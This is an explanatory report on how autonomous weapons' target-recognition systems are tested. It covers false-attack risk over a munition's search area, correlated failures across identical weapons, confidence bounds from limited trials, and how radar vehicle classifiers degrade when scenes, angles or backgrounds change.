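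Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, makes the same point with two weapons that home in on radar transmitters. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has already located, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. Even if both had the same seeker with the same flaw, the Harpy would be more likely to attack something by mistake.

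Manufacturers tend to present a large search area as an advantage. FAS's *Critical Targets*, a briefing slide about an American search munition called LOCAAS, lists both "minimum collateral damage" and a search capability of up to 100 square nautical miles for a dispenser of four, or about 86 square kilometres per munition. At an α of 0.01, a munition that searched all of its share and found no target would have a 58% chance of attacking a false target. The slide gives no false target attack rate, so readers cannot use it to check the claim about collateral damage.

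Shrinking the search area also lowers the chance of success, unless better reconnaissance has narrowed down where the target is. Suppose the target could be anywhere in the 50 square kilometres of farmland and the commander sends the munition to search only five of them. The chance of a false attack falls from 84% to 38%, but the chance of success falls from 13% to 5%, because the target is usually outside the searched area.

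Sending more munitions also increases the number of false attacks, which the mission success rate does not measure. Jacques notes that dividing an area among several munitions raises the chance of success. With ten munitions searching five square kilometres of farmland each, that chance rises from 13% to 50%. But only one munition has a real target in its sector, and each of the other nine has a 39% chance of attacking a false one. The expected number of false attacks rises from 0.84 to about 3.8.

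### The system operating characteristic

A sensor's ROC curve shows the tradeoff, for each object, between missing real targets and mistaking false targets for real ones. *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005) plots a similar tradeoff for a whole mission. The horizontal axis is the planner's limit on the probability of attacking at least one false target. The vertical axis is the highest achievable probability of attacking at least one real target within that limit. Calculating the curve requires the sensor's ROC curve, the aircraft's speed and endurance, and an intelligence estimate of how many real and false targets are in the area.

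In Kish's hypothetical example, a commander wants a better than 50% chance of attacking a single important target in a heavily defended area, and a less than 30% chance of attacking anything else. The analysts draw curves for weapons with one, two, three and five warheads, and none of them meets both conditions. Unlike any accuracy score for the sensor, the curves show the commander before launch that the options are to accept more risk, accept a lower chance of success or not use the weapon.

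Extra warheads help only if the planner tolerates some false attacks. Kish found that under a strict limit on false attacks, extra warheads added nothing and in one case made performance very slightly worse.

Kish and colleagues quantify the trade-off between attacking the target and avoiding false attacks for a munition that meets an average of 25 false targets during its search. At the setting that gives the best chance of attacking the target, the munition attacks the target in 54% of missions and a false target in 32%. If the planner allows false attacks in at most 20% of missions, it attacks the target in 48%. Giving up six percentage points of success to avoid twelve points of false attacks may be worthwhile, but how worthwhile depends on what the false targets are.

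In those results, a wrong attack in one mission out of three in the first case, and one out of five in the second, comes from per-object error rates that look harmless. By the formulas behind them, the munition wrongly attacks about 2.5% of the false targets it meets in the first case and 1.3% in the second.

Their sensor curve is a convenient formula, not a measurement of a real weapon, so the numbers only illustrate the method. A real curve would also apply only to one area and one estimate of what is in it. Kish and colleagues use α for the density of false targets alone, which Jacques calls η.

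### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that false targets lie scattered at random, that the weapon's error rates stay fixed and that no enemy interferes.

Vehicles gather in car parks, farmyards and traffic jams rather than scattering at random. Kish allows the density of objects to vary across the area, but he makes two assumptions that a line of buses violates: that the number of objects in each part of the area is independent of the number in the others, and that finding two objects in the same tiny patch is practically impossible.

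Suppose there are ten search areas of 50 square kilometres with an average α of 0.01, but all the confusable objects are in one of them. With no target present, the model gives a 39% chance of a false attack in each area. The true chance is zero in nine areas and 99% in the tenth, an average of about 10%. The model therefore overstates the average risk but badly understates the risk in the tenth area. The commander needs the density of confusable objects in the area the weapon will search, at the time it will be there.

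Fixed error rates are also unrealistic. Jacques acknowledges that any seeker of this kind recognises targets better from some angles than from others, and suggests using separate error rates for each angle. The same reasoning applies to weather and light. If fog doubled the chance of attacking a confusable object, α in the desert would rise from 0.01 to 0.02. The chance of success would fall from 50% to 40%, and the chance of a false attack when no target is present would rise from 39% to 63%.

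An enemy can distort the estimate more than fog can. Ten decoys in the desert area, each with a 50% chance of attracting an attack, would raise the average number of false targets that attract one from 0.5 to 5.5 and cut the chance of success from 50% to 12%. The enemy could also park a missile launcher in a lorry depot, so that the target is no longer equally likely to be anywhere, as the estimate assumes. The munition would then meet most of the objects it could mistake for the launcher just as it approached the launcher itself, and the people nearby would be civilians.

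The calculation also assumes that the weapon can attack only once. That holds for a munition that is destroyed when it attacks, but a reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking. With enough ammunition, it would make five false attacks on average over the farmland.

### A hundred copies of one weapon

Suppose an army launches 100 identical weapons, and each has a 1% chance of attacking a false target. The expected number of false attacks is one, whether or not the weapons tend to fail together. But the probabilities of zero, one or many false attacks are very different in the two cases.

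| 100 weapons, 1% chance each | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of one hundred | practically zero | 1% |

If each of 100 weapons has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them behave correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The army should expect a mistake or two per mission and can plan for them. If the errors instead come from one flaw that triggers all the weapons at once, 99 missions out of 100 go perfectly, and in the remaining one all 100 weapons fail together and cause a massacre. A long run of clean missions would be only weak evidence against such a flaw, and launching more copies in the same conditions would add little evidence.

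Identical weapons share their software, and with it most of their flaws. For this reason Scharre wants armed forces to consider the "aggregate damage potential" of every autonomous weapon of one type in use at the same time. Human errors are less dangerous in this respect, he argues, because thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. (People can still share an error if they all rely on the same faulty intelligence.)

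Scharre describes a failure that affected several piloted aircraft at once. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost the use of all their onboard computers when they crossed the International Date Line. Testers knew about the line but had not found out what the software would do there. Scharre's source is a retired general's remarks on CNN.

Fully shared errors are an extreme case. More often, a difficult situation will make every weapon somewhat more likely to fail. Suppose that on one day in 20, bad light raises each weapon's chance of a false attack to 10%, from about 0.5% on other days. The average is still 1%, but the chance of five or more false attacks in one operation is about 5%, compared with 0.3% if the errors were independent.

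To show how such correlation arises, Jacques imagines three kinds of non-target that a munition mistakes for a target 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, mixed so that the average is 10%. If one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the object is probably of a kind that is more easily mistaken, so the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake rises from 10% to 14.5%.

This weakens the safeguard of letting a munition attack only after a second one has confirmed the target. Jacques simulated two munitions flying the same path under this rule. With an α of 0.05 and a kill probability of 0.8, the rule raised their success rate from 20% to 49%. With an α of 0.005, it lowered the rate from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes failed to confirm a real target. But he treated their errors as independent, and he warned that munitions following the same path in the same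 direction will probably behave alike. For example, two munitions running the same software may both mistake a tractor for a tank if they approach it from the same angle.

Using software from two suppliers might help if they trained it on different data. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared the mistakes of image classifiers. Two networks of quite different design trained on the same images generally overlapped more in their mistakes than two networks of the same design trained on very different images. The paper suggests that flexible networks all pick up the same shortcuts in the data. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) likewise found that errors became less correlated as training methods and data diverged. Neither paper tested target recognition, but if two suppliers trained their software on the same few pictures of an enemy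 vehicle, the two systems could well make many of the same mistakes.

They could also share errors if both started from the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks (*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, 2025). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time in one dataset and 42% in another, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed more often. If recognition software behaves the same way, improving each weapon would make a fleet's mistakes less frequent but more similar.

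Adding more weapons to a fleet doesn't reduce the risk of a failure they all share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves this for fleets of financial software agents that run on one model. Individual failures average out as the fleet grows, but the risk of a common failure stays the same. A fleet in which every agent runs a different model can also have a common risk, if the agents react to one another and the strength of their reactions depends on their surroundings. The proofs concern finance, but drones that pass target reports to each other have a similar structure, and one drone's mistake could spread to the others.

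Using a mixture of recognition programs has drawbacks too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which is about decisions such as hiring and lending, concludes that a mixture of algorithms uses information better than a single algorithm if the single one is only about as good as each algorithm in the mixture. A force that replaced one excellent recognition program with several poor ones might lose more than it gained.

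Different programs will also classify the same object differently. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a hypothetical case in which two loitering munitions from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence, and jamming prevents them from contacting a human operator. Somebody has to decide before launch what the munitions should do in such a case. A rule to hold fire when the classifications conflict can save the crew of a friendly personnel carrier, but it will sometimes let an enemy tank escape.

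## How many tests must stand behind a performance figure?

The mission calculations took the weapon's error rates as given, but testers can only estimate those rates from a limited number of trials, so those calculations are uncertain too. Suppose testers show the desert munition 150 confusable objects and it tries to attack three of them, which matches the example's rate of one in 50. A munition that attacks one in 20 would still attack three or fewer about 5% of the time. With that munition, the chance of a false attack when no target is present would be 71%, compared with 39% in the example.

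A confidence bound quantifies this uncertainty by giving the highest true error rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level.

### Runs without an error

The simplest case is a weapon that passes every trial. If it makes an error with probability p each time, its chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the bound at 95% confidence:

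p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When a weapon completes n trials without an error, testers can set an upper bound on its error rate. They rule out any higher rate because a weapon with that rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect run. Beyond about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3 divided by n.

| Trials without an error | Error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
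| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| about 12,000 | 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000 |

A weapon that passes six trials may be excellent, but one that fails a quarter of the time also has an 18% chance of passing all six, so the bound is not an estimate of the weapon's quality. The last row applies to the classifier on the public road, which needed a false-positive rate of about 1 in 4,000 to reach 95% precision. To demonstrate that rate, the classifier would have to be tested on about 12,000 civilian vehicles without a false positive.

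Each error during the test increases the number of trials needed. Showing that a weapon's error rate is at most 1% takes 299 trials with no errors, 473 with one error and 628 with two. The weapon also has to be much better than the 1% requirement to have a good chance of passing. One with a true error rate of 0.5% would complete 299 trials without an error only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time.

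### "Six for six"

In January 2024 Rear Admiral James Aiken, commander of the US Navy's 4th Fleet, described a live firing in which an unmanned boat and an unmanned aircraft shared information and fired a partner country's missiles at six fast patrol boats. "We were six for six," he said. Nextgov's *The Pentagon is already testing tomorrow’s AI-powered swarm drones, ships* (2024) reported the remark and placed the firing at UNITAS, a multinational naval exercise in July 2023.

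That is probably the wrong exercise. Defense News' *US Navy operationalizes drones in 4th Fleet’s UNITAS event* (2023), which drew on a call with Aiken, describes drones that watched a target ship, identified it and assessed the damage, but does not mention six boats. Fabey (2024), in *Surface Navy 2024*, reported on a different event at Key West, Florida, in which an unmanned boat launched six South Korean Poniard rockets and hit every target, using targeting information from an unmanned aircraft. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Hybrid Fleet Campaign Event Evaluates Technology For Future Operations* (2023) dates the Key West event to October and lists UNITAS separately. The number of shots, the foreign rocket and the pair of unmanned craft all match Aiken's description, so he most likely meant Key West, though this is an inference.

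Six hits out of six leave a miss rate of up to 39% possible. Fabey adds that the rocket had scored ten consecutive hits from this type of boat, which would lower the bound to 26%. But that holds only if the count began with the first shot, because any earlier miss belongs in the calculation too. The U.S. Navy (2024) announced another successful Poniard firing off Hawaii the following July, but didn't say how many rockets it fired or how many hit, so an outsider can't add those shots to the total.

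The six hits also do not measure an autonomous weapon's choice of targets. Textron makes both unmanned craft, and its *Aerosonde and CUSV uncrewed systems perform full sensor-to-shooter coordination* says that a human still operates them and that Navy personnel used the aircraft's data to make tactical decisions. In a comparable firing by US naval forces in the Middle East that autumn, an operator ashore made the engagement decisions, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. A photo caption from U.S. Fleet Forces Command describes a rocket from the Key West event as inert, so that shot tested the aim but not the warhead. Hits on real targets, however many, also set no upper limit on the false-positive rate.

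### Twelve thousand frames or twenty trials?

The formula assumes independent trials, meaning that the result of one doesn't help to predict the result of another. Video breaks this assumption because neighbouring frames show the same object from nearly the same angle in the same light, so a classifier that gets one right will almost always get the next one right as well. A drone that films a parked lorry for 20 seconds at 30 frames a second records 600 frames, and 20 such passes produce 12,000. If the classifier never mistakes a lorry for a tank, its manufacturer could claim 12,000 error-free trials, enough for the public road, even though the frames aren't independent.

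Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

N is the total number of frames, m is the number in each pass, and ρ is the correlation between results within a pass, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.9, the 12,000 frames are equivalent to 22 independent trials and the bound is about 13%. If ρ is only 0.1, they are equivalent to 197 trials and the bound is 1.5%. When a test produces no errors, testers cannot estimate ρ from it, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count each pass as one trial, which gives 20 trials and a bound of 14%.

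Test passes over the same vehicle may not be independent. Twenty passes over one lorry still sample only one lorry. Testers need many different vehicles if they want the figure to apply to unfamiliar ones, and many days if they want it to apply to a whole winter.

Developers can make the problem worse by putting frames from the same video in both the training data and the test data, because they then test the classifier on frames almost identical to the ones it learned from. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls it a best practice for professional testers to help divide the data.

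### Chosen tests and averaged conditions

A developer who chooses the tests can make a weapon look better than it is without being dishonest. Engineers naturally schedule demonstrations for good weather and use targets they know. They may also publish only the series that went well. If a weapon misses a quarter of its shots and the developer runs five series of six shots, there is a 62% chance that at least one series is perfect. To prevent this, testers can set the conditions, the number of trials and the definition of a failure before the first shot, and then report every series.

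The Key West event had mixed purposes. Aiken said beforehand that it would "push boundaries and risk failure", but U.S. Fleet Forces Command describes it as an opportunity for senior leaders to see the systems. It had 305 participants, including 18 industry partners. A firing in front of such an audience may still be a fair test, but a commander can't judge that from the score alone.

A weapon's average accuracy can also be much higher than its accuracy in particular conditions. Suppose a weapon makes nine errors in 300 trials, so it is right 97% of the time. If all nine errors came in the 30 trials held at dusk, it was right in only 70% of those trials, and a commander who plans to attack at dusk should use the lower figure.

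A weapon can also pass every trial and still be unreliable in one condition. If it passes all 300 trials but only six took place in fog, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1% overall and 39% in fog. A weapon that fails in a third of foggy trials would still have a 9% chance of passing all six. The overall figure applies only to missions with the same mix of conditions as the test, in this case with fog 2% of the time.

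### How quickly the conditions multiply

The obvious remedy is to test each combination of conditions separately. Consider a modest list:

- five kinds of terrain
- four kinds of weather
- six sensor angles
- ten types of target
- four states of countermeasures (none, netting, decoys and jamming)

Multiplying these gives 4,800 combinations. To demonstrate an error rate no higher than 1% in each of them, testers would need 299 error-free trials per combination, or about 1.4 million in total. At ten live trials a day, that would take more than 390 years. Even six error-free trials per combination would take about eight years, and would not rule out an error rate of 39% in any of them. Distinguishing day, dusk and night would triple the number of trials and the time needed.

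The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in the input can alter the output and the models are often opaque. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls the number of possible interactions between an autonomous system and the world "unmanageably large".

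Sensitivity to small changes is the harder of these difficulties, because it undermines the usual way of filling gaps between tests. If an artillery shell flies as predicted at 10 and 20 degrees Celsius, testers can be fairly confident about 15 degrees. They have much less reason to be confident that a classifier that recognises a tank from 30 and 50 degrees above the horizon will recognise it from 40. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, argues that testers need to understand how a system makes decisions before they can draw conclusions about untested scenarios. It adds that manufacturers' proprietary claims have already turned several otherwise understandable systems into black boxes.

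### What the 2025 guidebooks ask for

The guidebook on AI-enabled systems asks testers to check the metric before they collect the numbers. According to the Department of Defense, using the wrong metric can do more harm than using none. Testers should find out which measure the developers optimised during training and whether it matches the purpose of the mission. A common choice is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (detection probability):

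F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score gives precision and recall equal weight. At its very high threshold, the invented road classifier had a precision of 95% and a recall of 53%, for an F1 score of 0.68. A classifier with those two figures reversed would have the same score, although nearly half of the objects it reported would be false targets. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers ask military users how much each kind of error matters.

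The guidebook asks testers to verify that the training and test sets are statistically similar and "sufficient in size, coverage, and representativeness". How much data is sufficient depends on the claim. Once someone has stated the error rate the mission can tolerate, the confidence bound gives a minimum number of tests. However, a test set that closely resembles the training data only shows how the model performs on similar data, and battlefield conditions may differ from both sets.

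To address that risk, the guidebook recommends that testers check separately whether the data cover realistic mission inputs, whether the labels include every category that matters, and whether categories and situations occur together as often as they do in reality. Testers should also ask which other missions the data remain valid for, and whether performance declines gradually or suddenly at the edge of that range. If a manufacturer doesn't let the government examine the model separately, testers should design trials around the failures typical of machine learning, such as poor worst-case performance.

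The guidebook on autonomous systems treats coverage mainly as a trade-off. Methods that examine huge numbers of circumstances rely on simplifying assumptions, while the most accurate tests, especially operational ones, are too slow and expensive to cover many. The Department of Defense concludes that no single method can provide enough evidence.

### Stretching a few live tests

Simulation offers the most trials. The guidebook on autonomous systems describes simulations that run faster than real time and test the software over trillions of scenarios. A million error-free runs would reduce the bound on the error rate to three in a million, but only in simulation. To check the simulator against reality, testers have to repeat some of the runs live. If 50 live trials all match the simulator's predictions, the two could still disagree in up to 6% of cases. Without other reasons to trust the simulator,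 the bound on the real error rate is therefore also about 6%, despite the million simulated runs.

Simulation is better at finding faults than at proving there are none. If the software attacks a simulated bus when the sun is low, testers can take a real bus to a range in the evening and check whether the same thing happens. Simulation also lets them try situations too dangerous to stage. Shared tools would make validation cheaper, and CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) calls on the Pentagon to supply developers and testers with common, validated simulations so that they don't each build their own.

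Developers can fill gaps in a collection of photographs with synthetic images, for example by rendering an enemy tank in snow or adding smoke to a real picture. The Department of Defense warns that a model trained on such images will work in the real world only if the images share the relevant correlations with real data, and that usually nobody knows in advance which correlations matter. The guidebook suggests comparing synthetic and real images by principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. A large mismatch points to a flaw in the synthetic images. A close match is weaker evidence that they are sound, because a classifier may rely on a detail that contributes little to the overall variation, such as an unnaturally sharp edge around each rendered tank. If the same program produced both the training and the test images, the classifier could get a perfect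 score by recognising that edge.

Designed experiments get more information from each live trial by varying several conditions at once. Testers can choose a set of trials that includes every pair of conditions at least once, such as every target type in every weather, instead of testing all 4,800 combinations. Pairing ten target types with six angles takes at least 60 trials, and a good design needs few more to cover the other pairs. But a fault may appear only when three conditions coincide. There are 96 combinations of weather, angle and countermeasure, so 60 trials would leave at least 36 of them untested. A single trial of a pair also reveals little, because a weapon that fails half the time under those conditions has an even chance of passing.

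Bayesian methods count earlier results as well as new ones. In a simple version, testers treat each old trial as a fraction w of a new one. If an earlier model of the weapon passed 200 trials and the current one has passed 100, the testers count the equivalent of 100 + 200w passed trials.

| Weight given to each old trial (w) | Effective trials | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
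| 0.5 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |

The method is sound if the weight w is right, but w depends on a judgment about how similar the two models are, and here the choice of w changes the result threefold. A commander who receives such a figure also needs to see the result with w set to zero.

### Building up the evidence in stages

Exhaustive testing is impossible, but Porter and colleagues argue that armed forces are already fielding autonomous systems and cannot wait for perfect methods. For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly, they propose a process modelled on the training of doctors. Developers train the system in all its skills, but the force first certifies and fields only the least risky one, under supervision. While the system does that job, it also records what it would have done with its riskier skills. If those records show that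 it would have acted safely and competently, the force gradually allows riskier tasks and reduces supervision.

An unarmed surveillance drone could run the targeting software and record each vehicle it would have attacked, which could supply far more trials than live firing ever will. A drone that passes 200 different civilian vehicles a day would have 12,000 encounters in 60 days. Somebody would still have to establish what each vehicle was. The same delivery vans may also return every morning, and peacetime roads may not resemble the front. Real enemy vehicles would remain rare, so the records would measure false positives much better than detection.

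The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends a different sequence, starting with large batches of trials on a single component, such as the target detector and its camera. Testers then move on to groups of connected components, the complete weapon and finally operational tests. At each stage they drop conditions in which the software is already known to fail or to succeed easily, and run the expensive trials in the conditions in between. This finds the limits of performance efficiently, but the failure rate in those selected conditions is not the failure rate of a mission. To calculate the mission failure rate, someone has to weight the failure rate in every condition by how often that condition will occur.

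Testing parts separately also gives weaker assurance about the whole weapon than about each part. If a detector, a classifier and a guidance unit each pass 299 trials, each has a bound of 1%, but the chain of three has a bound of about 3%, and the confidence that all three bounds hold together could be as low as 86%. These figures hold only if the parts behave in the weapon as they did on the bench. A classifier tested on sharp, centred pictures may receive blurred, half-hidden ones from the detector. The Department of Defense therefore considers integration tests necessary, but cautions that even they won't reveal every unintended effect.

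In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about combining evidence. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and asked whether these would work for agentic AI, software that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and remembers earlier work. They found that established practice rests on eight assumptions, including that behaviour is repeatable, and concluded that agentic systems weaken all eight. A test programme can therefore meet every procedural requirement without justifying conclusions about the system in the field.

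They think testers can still support narrow claims once the methods mature, for example that a system stays within a defined mission or that its results vary by a known amount from run to run. Their paper excludes classical machine learning, so it applies to an ordinary image classifier only by analogy. It applies more directly to software that plans a drone's whole mission, where each output becomes the next input and an early error can alter every later step.

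### After a software update

Retraining can change a model's response to any image, including those it used to classify correctly, so the bound from the old trials strictly applies only to the old version. Testers can extend a slightly looser bound to the new version by running both versions on the same stored images. If the two agree on all 2,995 independent images, they probably disagree on at most 0.1% of similar ones, so an old bound of 1% becomes 1.1%, at somewhat lower confidence. This comparison is less useful if developers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same stored set. It also covers only the classifier, so a change to the flight controls or the camera would require new flights.

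Test evidence can also go out of date when nobody has updated the system. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory is, for testing purposes, a different system from one week to the next. They recommend monitoring such systems in service, repeating the baseline measurements, setting conditions under which the evidence expires, and naming someone to own the remaining uncertainty. For a weapon with a fixed classifier, the appearance of a new enemy vehicle or type of camouflage would be a sensible expiry condition.

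Frequent software updates make it harder to gather evidence in stages. If the surveillance drone needs 60 days to pass 12,000 vehicles and its developers retrain the software every month, they will replace each version before it reaches that count. The force would have to either freeze the software for two months or accept a weaker bound for each version.

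## Why does target recognition get worse outside the test set?

A classifier that passes 12,000 independent trials on dry summer roads could have a false-positive rate many times higher in snow, and more summer trials would never reveal that.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data the system receives in use. It changes the system's detection probability and false-positive rate, whereas a scarcity of targets lowers precision without changing either rate.

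Detection probability and false-positive rate need not change together. On the public road where one vehicle in 200 is military, the invented classifier had a precision of about 19%. Precision would fall to 11% if snow either halved the detection probability or doubled the false-positive rate, but in the second case the system would report about 800 civilian vehicles as targets instead of 400. Studies of distribution shift often report only the share of vehicles the software labelled correctly, which doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

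### What changes between the test and the mission

Several things can change, often at the same time:

- The sensor or its viewing angle. A camera looking down at 15 degrees shows mostly the side of a tank, while one at 60 degrees shows mostly the roof.
- Weather and season. Snow covers both the ground and part of the vehicle.
- The background. Buildings and trees hide parts of a vehicle that stood in the open during the test.
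- The targets. Crews bolt on extra armour, and a damaged tank may have lost its turret.
- The bystanders. A classifier without a label for an unfamiliar farm machine may give it the label of something it resembles.
- The quality of the data. Dirt on a lens, vibration or a failing sensor can blur or corrupt the image.
- The enemy's behaviour. Enemy forces hide targets and make other objects resemble them. Unlike the weather, they can look for conditions in which the software fails and then repeat them.

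### Recognising a vehicle by the ground around it

Training adjusts a neural network until its labels match the ones people gave the training images. Nothing in this process marks the vehicle as the part that matters. If developers photographed one model of truck in a gravel yard and another on grass, the gravel predicts the label as well as the truck does, and the network may rely on either. Researchers call a cue like the gravel a shortcut.

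The best-documented case comes from synthetic aperture radar, which images the ground using echoes collected along an aircraft's path and works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have mostly tested vehicle recognition in these images on MSTAR, a public American collection that shows ten military vehicles. Networks now score about 99% under its "standard operating condition", in which researchers train them on images taken at a depression angle (how steeply the sensor looks down) of 17 degrees and test them at 15 degrees.

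In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how much of a network's recognition score depends on the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the centre of every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and then trained and tested a modern network on the frames. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

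The training and test images in MSTAR share the same clutter, meaning the radar echoes from everything except the vehicle. A network that has learned the clutter therefore loses little accuracy in the standard test, as *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) also lists the shared background among MSTAR's major flaws.

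Shaya reports that researchers first warned about the problem in 2004 and 2005, and describes two later experiments. In one, a trained network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when researchers removed the ground around the vehicles. This drop probably overstates the network's reliance on the ground, because the training set contained nothing like a vehicle surrounded by blank space. Another group ran a fairer test by substituting different ground, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

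A network can identify the vehicles without using the ground around them. Shaya trained one on only the central part of each image, and it scored 98.5%. But a network trained on whole images can use the vehicle, the ground or both, and nobody can tell from a score of 99% which it used.

### Why a random split hides the shortcut

Developers often shuffle their images and set aside perhaps 30% for testing. Shuffling gives the training and test sets the same mix of places, days and sensors, so a cue that predicts the label in one set also predicts it in the other.

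Suppose 90% of a developer's tank pictures show grass and 90% of the lorry pictures show tarmac. A program that calls everything on grass a tank would have a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 when tested on a random sample of these pictures. In a district where every vehicle is parked on grass, the same program would report every lorry as a tank. Testing it on ten thousand more pictures with the original mix of backgrounds would make the two estimates more precise but would not reveal this problem.

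The remedy is a held-out test, in which developers keep every image from some place, season or sensor out of training and test on those images. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes a radar collection that allows this, with images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles and in two radar bands. In one official test, the network trains on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil and is then tested on images from a city, a factory site and woodland.

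Shaya ran both a shuffled test and this scene-change test. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that the network labelled correctly in each.

| What the images contained | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, shuffled | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle and nearby ground only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
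| Guessing | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Shaya had also set aside a tenth of the images from the sandstone and bare soil, and the network scored 96.8% on these. A developer who tested only on such images would have reported that score for a program that correctly identifies fewer than one in four vehicles elsewhere.

In the new scenes, removing most of the background raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background was causing some of the network's errors. But those eight points are a small part of the 74-point drop. Some of the rest may also come from the ground, because the square that Shaya left visible was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle filled only about a third of it. Other causes probably affect the image of the vehicle itself. *ATRNet-STAR* describes buildings and trees that cast radar shadows over vehicles, and nearby trees whose echoes overlap with those of the vehicles. Training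 a network to ignore the background would therefore recover only part of the lost accuracy.

Starting from a larger pretrained model does not solve the problem either. Shaya found that SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the ordinary network's score on whole MSTAR images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79% and the ordinary network 73%, which suggests that SARATR-X relied more on the ground. It scored 16.8% in the new scenes. The official benchmark ranks the two kinds of network in the opposite order on new scenes, so it is unclear which is better, but both did badly.

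A commander cannot read the 22.8% as the accuracy of a weapon, because the task was to tell 40 civilian types apart, and confusing two models of bus would do no harm. The collection contains no military vehicles, so it cannot measure how often a network would label a bus as a tank, in new scenes or familiar ones.

### What to hold out

A test can reveal only the effects of conditions that differ between its training and test images. *SAR-GTR* (2025) describes a test for a change of sensor, with about 27,700 training images from one radar band and a similar number of test images from another. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) uses another vehicle collection to separate the effects of angle and time. In one part, researchers train on images taken in July at 26 degrees and test at steeper angles. In another, they keep the angle and change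 the date. If they changed both at once, they could measure the total loss in performance but wouldn't know whether to collect images from more angles or more seasons.

Held-out tests need enough places as well as enough images. The scene-change test has 77,791 test images but only three new scenes. Shaya's network scored 24%, 22% and 20% in those scenes, so one unusual location probably didn't cause the failure, but three scenes are a small sample of the places where an army might fight.

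A held-out test also becomes unreliable if developers adjust the software after each attempt until it does well in the held-out city, because they have then in effect trained it on that city. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf make a similar complaint about MSTAR, whose test images every researcher already knows. They also count more than 33 versions of its "extended operating conditions", which test changes of angle, vehicle version, image noise and other factors. Two papers that both report success under extended conditions may be based on quite different tests.

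Even a deliberately varied collection leaves out difficult cases. In ATRNet-STAR, some heavily hidden vehicles are unlabelled, so the accuracy figures exclude some of the vehicles that were hardest to recognise. The vehicles were also parked apart from each other, and car parks were left for later. The flights took place mostly at night, in light wind and without rain, so the data cannot be used to measure the effect of a storm.

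### A steeper view

Viewing angle is the easiest shift to measure because testers can set it precisely. In the usual MSTAR test, researchers train a network on images taken at 17 degrees and test it on three vehicles at steeper angles. Accuracy averaged 98% at 30 degrees and 76% at 45 degrees across the methods that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports similar accuracy for four vehicles at 30 degrees, 96% for a standard network and 98% for one trained to rely less on the background. A 13-degree change therefore has little effect on accuracy on MSTAR.

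A similar change in depression angle reduces accuracy far more on ATRNet-STAR than on MSTAR. Shaya trained networks at some depression angles and tested them at others, always with 230 images of each vehicle. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling three military ones apart, which may explain much of the difference from MSTAR. A manufacturer that says its software tolerates a 15-degree change has to specify which vehicles the software was distinguishing.

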